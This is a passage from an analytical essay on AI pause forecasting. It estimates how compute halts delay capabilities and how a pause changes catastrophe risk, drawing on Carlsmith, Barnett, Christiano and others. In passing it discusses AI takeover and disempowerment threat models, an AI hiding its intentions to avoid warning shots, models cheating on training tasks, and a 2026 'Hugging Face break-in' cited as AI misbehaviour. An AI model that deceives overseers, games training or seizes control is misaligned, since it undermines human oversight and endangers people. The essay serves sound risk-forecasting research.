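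If companies stop all frontier training for 12 months but keep buying chips and continue algorithm research at half speed, effective compute still grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × √3, or about 6.5. That is 77% of a normal year's growth on a logarithmic scale. If progress after the halt depends only on effective compute, the halt therefore delays it by 23% of a year.

| What continues during the 12-month halt | Growth in effective compute | Delay afterwards |
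|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases, and research on algorithms at half speed | 6.5 times | 2.7 months |
| Chip purchases only | 3.75 times | 5.5 months |
| Only the fall in the price of computing | 1.5 times | 10 months |
| Nothing | None | 12 months |

The 2023 open letter's proposal is closest to the first row. The true delay would probably be longer than 2.7 months. Companies can't instantly use a year's worth of new chips, and a large training run takes months. Researchers would also spend the year without better models to help them, which would slow them more now that AI speeds up so much of their work. Investors might stop paying for new chips if no new models were coming.

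When only American companies halt, their lead over China limits the delay further.

A halt can also delay progress for longer than the halt lasts. Staff may leave, a supplier may sell its chips to someone else, or the government may not allow work to resume on time. The more activities a halt covers, the more likely these problems are.

### Delay that nobody chose

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a paper from November 2025, projects delays far longer than any the Swift panel considered likely. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

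In the paper's model, time horizons grow when companies train with more computing power or find better algorithms. Researchers find those algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. If both computing power and time horizons have grown at steady rates, the model implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of time horizons. If growth in the number of human researchers is included, the growth rate of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

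The delay from 2029 to 2033 for month-long tasks is based on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do such tasks 80% of the time, rather than half the time, is delayed by seven years, because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown begins. If each increase in computing power also brings smaller gains than the last, even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. The paper tests the relationship between computing power and progress on two families of open models, and it fits fairly well, though returns seem to level off slightly for the largest ones.

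These dates are already outdated. The paper assumed that time horizons would double every 7 months, the trend METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

If a working month is 167 hours, the length of tasks AI can complete must double about 2.6 more times to reach one month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes until about September 2027, before the projected slowdown in computing power starts, so the four-year delay to this milestone no longer applies.

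Slower growth would also delay longer tasks. Tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours are about 6.2 doublings away, so AI would reach them by the autumn of 2028 at the current pace. If the growth rate halved from January 2028, AI would reach them about nine months later. That is close to the Swift panel's mean delay from deliberate pacing, though the milestones differ.

The faster trend is also evidence against the paper's central assumption. Computing power would have had to start growing nearly twice as fast to explain a doubling time of 3.6 months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that computing growth has not accelerated but that AI's help with research has. The paper explicitly rules out a feedback loop in which AI's research work speeds up progress without more computing power. If Tadepalli is right that experiments received far more computing power than usual,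 the paper's assumption would be more plausible.

Time horizons are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 test set and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for such uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would move the dates above by about four months either way.

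Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that horizons estimated from test scores, at 80% reliability, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold gap would put performance on real work about 18 months behind performance on the tests. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the lag. The lag would leave much more time for shortages and laws to have an effect.

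### Power, chips and money

The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects grid connection delays and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity to limit growth. Money is also getting tighter. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that construction has led Alphabet and Meta to spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

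None of this shows that computing growth is about to stop. Commitments on that scale mean that many chips and buildings are already on the way, so a shortage of money would probably slow growth more in the early 2030s than in 2027. Genewein and colleagues also point out that the cost of scaling could become a major bottleneck if progress depends on more computing power, but only a minor one if it comes from better algorithms.

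Davidson's view is in between. He thinks that a twofold speed-up from AI labour rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, but that the limit could still matter later. He expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI automates AI research, even without a runaway acceleration.

These limits already belong in T, so adding a separate allowance for chip shortages to T + D would count them twice. The opposite mistake is to leave them out by assuming that a no-pacing forecast means unlimited chips.

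### When the causes affect each other

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence. Six are technical:

- Developers could run out of good training data.
- The cost of chips, energy and other resources could grow too fast.
- Today's neural networks might be the wrong approach.
- Research could get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- AI trained on human concepts might struggle to form new ones.
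- People might be unable to test systems more capable than themselves.

The seventh is a deliberate slowdown, which the report calls plausible. It treats backlash, accidents, regulation and slowdown as factors that can each change the others. An accident makes the public more willing to give up some progress for safety, and governments respond with stricter thresholds or liability. Further scaling may then become politically or commercially infeasible, though still technically possible. The report also describes economic and military competition, which works against a slowdown by rewarding states for adopting powerful technology. It considers coordinated global regulation elusive and "perhaps unrealistic".

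The report gives no probabilities for any of this, so a forecaster can't use it directly to calculate D. It is mainly useful as a warning about adding up delays from separate causes. The technical obstacles can also affect the political ones. Local anger about new data centres could grow into support for limits on AI itself. A chip shortage could reduce that support by slowing progress and making accidents less likely.

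Technical and deliberate delays can overlap, just as delays from different political routes can. If a power shortage would have delayed a training run for six months and a pause covers the same period, T + D counts those six months twice, unless the panelists allowed for the overlap. A pause could also relieve the shortage by giving power companies time to catch up.

The table shows how much weight each source gives the two kinds of cause.

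| Source | Technical causes | Deliberate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar, using the Swift panel | Only as part of the no-pacing dates | Mean delay of about 8 months; 19% chance of a year or more |
| Lifland and colleagues | Part of the forecast, with no separate figure | No substantial slowdown, by assumption |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | The only cause; four years for its main milestone | Not considered |
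| Davidson | Computing limits are plausible; no probability | Not estimated |
| Genewein and colleagues | Six of seven obstacles; no probabilities | One of seven; no probability |

None of these forecasters estimates both kinds of delay for the same milestone. Which kind deserves more weight depends mostly on T. If TED-AI is expected in 2027 or 2028, companies have already ordered most of the chips they would use to build it, so a decision to slow down is the more likely cause of a long delay. If it is expected in the 2030s, both legislation and limits on electricity and money have time to take effect.

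## From the chance of a pause to the chance of catastrophe

Many people who ask how long a pause would delay TED-AI mainly want to know whether it would prevent a disaster. The simplest way to include a pause in an estimate of that risk has the same form as the sum for timelines:

P(catastrophe) = P(pause) × P(catastrophe | pause) + P(no pause) × P(catastrophe | no pause)

Catastrophe here means that AI systems kill most people or permanently take control away from humanity. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a pause and 15% with one, and a pause has a 20% chance of happening. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30%, or 27%. Even a pause that removed all the risk would lower the overall figure only to 24%, because there is an 80% chance that no pause happens.

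### Dangerous worlds and their warning shots

The formula is always correct, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. Oscar warns that the simple calculation is too pessimistic. If AI is more dangerous than expected, it will probably cause more warning shots, which make major pacing more likely. The worlds without it are therefore somewhat safer than average.

In the example below, two worlds are equally likely and a pause halves the risk in both.

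| | Dangerous world | Mild world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Risk with a pause | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of a pause, if danger makes no difference | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Total risk in that case | 45% | 9% | 27% |
| Chance of a pause, if danger brings warning shots | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Total risk in that case | 41.25% | 9.75% | 25.5% |

The overall chance of a pause is 20% in both cases. But when warning shots make a pause more likely in the dangerous world, the total chance of catastrophe falls by another 1.5 percentage points, because the pause tends to happen where it prevents the most harm.

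The same link makes a pause look less useful than it is. With warning shots, the risk is 22.5% in cases with a pause and 26.25% in cases without one. Comparing those figures suggests that a pause cuts the risk by a seventh, when it actually halves it. If a pause cut the risk by only a quarter, the figures would be 33.75% with a pause and 26.25% without one, and a pause would appear to increase the risk.

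Danger could also make a pause less likely. An AI that hides its intentions well is more dangerous than a clumsy one and causes fewer warning shots. Very fast progress is also dangerous and leaves legislators less time. Swapping the 35% and the 5% in the table raises the total to 28.5%, so the simple calculation would then be too optimistic. Oscar's version seems right for visible misbehaviour like the Hugging Face break-in, but less so for successful deception.

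Forecasters can avoid the problem by describing two or three kinds of world and asking a panel about each separately. The panel would estimate how likely each world is, how likely a pause is in it, and how much a pause would change the risk there.

### What decides whether a pause lowers the risk

So far, the halving has been an assumption. Whether a real pause would achieve it depends partly on how people use the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joseph Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks the main use should be alignment research. He considers human researchers too scarce and slow, so he wants AI systems to do much of the work. The rules of a pause would then have to leave safety researchers enough computing power and access to strong models.

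Others would use the time to produce smarter people who could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, so a two-year pause would do little to help. Simulating whole human brains on computers might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Very short pauses achieve almost nothing under any plan. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

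When the pause happens also matters. Gan divides the danger into state hazard, which comes from having powerful models in use, and step hazard, which comes from training stronger ones that nobody yet understands. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues, falling as safety researchers learn more. Gan's model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe by the time of TED-AI if development continues at full speed, and 40% if there is a 12-month pause at the start of the modelled period. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match them, so they are not evidence that a pause would work this well.

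The model is more informative about timing. Gan's formulas imply that the same 12-month pause about three months before TED-AI would lower the risk only to about 67%, because some of the danger would already have passed and people would spend a year using much more dangerous models. Safety research would have to be about four times as productive during the later pause to bring the risk down to 40%. That is possible, since stronger models give researchers more to study and more help. Amodei prefers a slowdown now to one in 2023 for this reason.

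Progress might also jump when the pause ends. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, they can train much larger models as soon as they restart, which leaves less time to study each new level of capability. Suppose a pause adds 12 months for safety research now, but the faster restart removes 6 months from the final stage before TED-AI. If a month of research in that stage is twice as useful as a month now, the pause produces no net benefit for safety research. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip purchases during the pause or the size of training runs after it.

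wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite. The post argues that investment drives AI's current pace and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest dry up. The two objections don't combine well. A jump requires companies to keep buying chips and a winter requires them to stop, so nobody should assign both a high probability.

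A pause might also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches TED-AI first, and its rival has a 40% chance. If the careful company pauses alone, its own risk falls to 10%, but the rival sometimes overtakes it. If the rival overtakes it more than a third of the time, the pause increases the total risk. Similarly, in Gan's model, requiring American companies to stay under a monthly ceiling on risk, or to wait before using new models to help with research, lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. Both kinds of rule slow the leader most in the final stage, when models are very capable and a rival can catch up. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the rival's safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

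An international pause delays this problem but doesn't remove it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithm research would probably slow during a pause, which would lengthen these times. He thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but doubts it could do so for decades. His greatest worry is that enforcing an international pause would concentrate power, for instance in one country that used military superiority to hold everyone else back. An estimate of only the risk of losing control to AI doesn't include this danger.

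### The cost of waiting

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent wars, more people die with each year of delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the same idea to humanity's survival. Superintelligence could reduce other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with those other risks.

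Carlsmith turns this into a rule: another year's delay is worthwhile if the reduction in AI risk outweighs the harm of waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which counts only people alive today, uses a death rate of 2.5% a year because it assumes people have an average of 40 years left. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high.

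These choices make a large difference. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 30% and each year of delay removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year lowers it by 6 percentage points and the second by 4.8.

| Cost of a year's delay | Years of delay worth having |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 4 |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | 10 |
| 0.1% (other existential risks only) | 19 |

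How fast the risk falls matters more than how high it starts. Bostrom finds that even if the risk starts at 99%, a long pause leaves people alive today worse off if the risk hardly falls. He concludes that they would benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and supports at least a few years, possibly many more. He also criticizes pause advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, because pursuing the last small reductions in risk could do more harm than it prevents.

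The calculation assumes that a year during a pause is no more dangerous than a year today. If models that exist when a pause begins help terrorists make biological weapons, the pause prolongs a period of higher danger. Carlsmith notes that this is a reason to pause earlier, before such models exist.

### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett, who gave a 10% to 50% chance of a legal delay of more than ten years, thinks such a delay would probably do more harm than good. He is unsure about brief pauses. He argues that the benefits of extra research time shrink as a pause gets longer, while the harm grows.

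Enforcement is one of those drawbacks. Countries can't stop each other from becoming tax havens, and he thinks breaking an AI pause would bring a far greater reward than being a tax haven. If human-level AI eventually needs only 10²⁴ operations, training it would cost about $1 million at 2023 prices. A ban that made chips ten times as expensive might offset only about a decade of falling prices. This is partly why he thinks a very long pause would require a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refuse to join. The damage to political culture could outlast the pause, as the effects of communist rule have outlasted it in eastern Germany.

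Barnett's other main downsides of a pause are lost wealth and medical progress, and the chance that the pause never ends. Over centuries, people might come to see a lack of technological change as natural, until some other disaster killed them.

Barnett's critics replied that nearly every government would give up on a pause before accepting a global police state. He answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. But if the critics are right, a forecaster should expect the pause to collapse, which shortens the expected delay without adding much risk of tyranny. Each of the two dangers also makes the other less likely, because a pause can become permanent only if someone manages to enforce it.

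Another reply was that, under a pause, governments could ban dangerous systems and still let scientists study safe ones, much as a ban on nuclear tests can leave laboratory work alone. Barnett said he would accept permanent rules against dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them. Much of this disagreement was therefore about what the word "pause" covers.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. By contrast, wolajacy argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate existential risk, and that now may be the best chance to build it.

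A forecaster can compare these views by rating how bad a permanent halt would be relative to catastrophe. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25% if it ends, but it might never end. For someone who considers a permanent halt as bad as a 40% chance of catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below one in three. For someone who considers it as bad as catastrophe itself, that chance must be below one in 15. Grace's position is easy to defend under the first view, but under the second she would have to be fairly confident that development would restart.

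Barnett also doubted that AI was very dangerous. In 2023 he pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow most of human morality, and he expected companies to train their systems to be kind because customers would want that. The break-in of July 2026 weakens this argument, but most models still behave well in ordinary use. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), one of the main disagreements between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was how much this good behavior reveals about far more capable systems.

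### Christiano's case for pausing now

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he argued for a pause as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

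The two takeover figures have different conditions, so they can illustrate the sum at the start of this section. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. If that is the risk once superintelligence arrives, the full-speed risk for the year is a third of 50%, or about 17%. If serious precautions would lower the year's risk to 3%, an overall risk of 10% implies that Christiano thinks those precautions have an even chance of being taken. He did not state the 3%, but asking him for his figure would be a good way to learn how much of his 10% depends on politics.

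Christiano wants the labs to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Without that protection, China could steal the most advanced system in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If an American lab then saw its models becoming dangerous, it could no longer stop without risking falling behind China. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, emphasizes that the thieves could take algorithmic discoveries as well as weights.

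A pause to improve security could reduce the risk even if nobody learned anything about alignment, because it would make a later pause easier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab discovers partway through an intelligence explosion that its models are unsafe. If it continues, the chance of catastrophe is 60%, and if it stops, 10%. With poor security, the lab feels able to stop only 20% of the time, so this situation adds 25 percentage points to the total risk. With good security, it can stop 80% of the time, and the situation adds only 10 points. An estimate that treats a pause as a single event would leave out this benefit.

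Christiano also thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Better methods for stopping models from cheating on their training tasks should help for the next few generations. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. If he is right, the labs need to be able to stop while AI systems are doing that work.

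Protecting a lab against a determined government might take years, so a pause that lasts until the labs are secure could be much longer than it sounds. Rivals would keep working on their own algorithms during that time, but better security would slow them because they would have less American research to copy.

The interview with Kokotajlo and Erdil includes a political objection: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that few people understand might end early, and campaigners could find it harder to win a second one. But waiting for better understanding is risky if Christiano's one-in-three estimate is anywhere near right. Waiting is less risky on Erdil's forecast, which gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

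### How published risk estimates treat institutions

Estimates of the risk from AI rarely include a separate figure for a pause. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report by Carlsmith, assigns probabilities to the steps of an argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and the forecast runs to 2070.

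| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at powerful tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
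| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches these premises to its own list of claims and, like Carlsmith, treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

Technical alignment has its own step, the third, while institutions have no separate step but affect several. A treaty could weaken the incentives in the second step, and a government that reacted to a trillion-dollar disaster could prevent the fifth. So Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step must already include some chance that people respond well. A forecaster who lowered the final 5% further to account for a pause would count part of that response twice.

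The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group consisted of subject experts, and nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that over eight weeks, the concerned group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

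How well society would respond to the dangers of advanced AI was one of four main sources of disagreement. The others were how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. The study did not estimate how much of the gap each explains. A sceptic who expects governments to stop dangerous AI in time would give a very different answer about a pause from one who thinks that won't be necessary.

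The groups also wanted different evidence. The questions that would most change the concerned group's minds were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. This suggests that warning shots could persuade people whom theoretical arguments do not, and Oscar expects more pacing in dangerous worlds for this reason. But answering one of the study's best short-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, so a single incident may not narrow it much.

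Another source is a play-money market on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on why things turn out well. An outcome is "okay" if humanity achieves at least a fifth of the value it could have had from advanced AI and people alive today do not die or suffer some other awful fate. In late March 2026, the three leading answers were all technical. Traders gave 17% to simply training an AI to be kind, 15% to ordinary alignment methods being easier than expected, and 13% to having AI solve the problem.

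Two answers depend mainly on deliberate delay. Traders gave 7% to worldwide coordination that holds back powerful AI until people enhance human intelligence or find another solution, and 5% to a tremendous effort that delays AI until researchers solve alignment. They gave another 8% to technology advancing slowly enough without deliberate delay.

The 12% is the probability that deliberate delay would be the main reason for a good outcome, assuming there is one, which is different from the chance of a pause. If a one-year pause gave researchers just enough time to make ordinary methods work, the market might resolve to those methods instead of delay. The prices also predate the summer's incidents and pauses, and traders would have to wait a very long time to collect.

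According to the market's description, splitting good outcomes into many categories, as its own list does, can make them seem more likely. Carlsmith's six steps could make catastrophe seem less likely, just as the chain of steps towards a federal law could make the law seem less likely.

| Source | Technical alignment | Coordinated restraint |
|---|---|---|
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | A separate step, with a 40% chance that alignment is much harder | Part of several steps; no figure |
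| Forecasting Research Institute | The subject of the concerned group's most informative questions | Part of society's response; no figure |
| Manifold market | 45% for the three leading answers | 12% for two answers |

### Alignment and restraint in the same sum

The effects of restraint and alignment aren't shares of a fixed total, so the table doesn't show that restraint matters about a quarter as much as alignment. A pause reduces the risk mainly by giving people time to make AI safer, so its value depends on how quickly safety research progresses.

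Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a pause, and there is a 20% chance of a pause that provides two extra years. If each extra year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the pause lowers the risk by 5.7 percentage points when it happens and by 1.1 points on average.

| Change | Average reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 points |
| Chance of a pause doubles to 40% | 2.3 points |
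| Each extra year removes a fifth of the risk instead of a tenth | 2.2 points |
| Both | 4.3 points |

Doubling both the chance of a pause and the rate of safety progress nearly quadruples the benefit. Carlsmith supports serious work on both for a similar reason. He expects any real pause to be imperfect and temporary, so he disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to abandon alignment research and work only for a ban.

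Success in either alignment research or securing a pause can still make the other less urgent. If better alignment methods cut the risk from 30% to 10% before any pause began, the same two-year pause would lower the risk by only a third as many percentage points. The two also compete for money and attention, and good news about alignment might weaken political support for a pause. A forecaster can include this loss of support by lowering the chance of a pause in scenarios where alignment goes well, which are also the scenarios where a pause would reduce risk the least.
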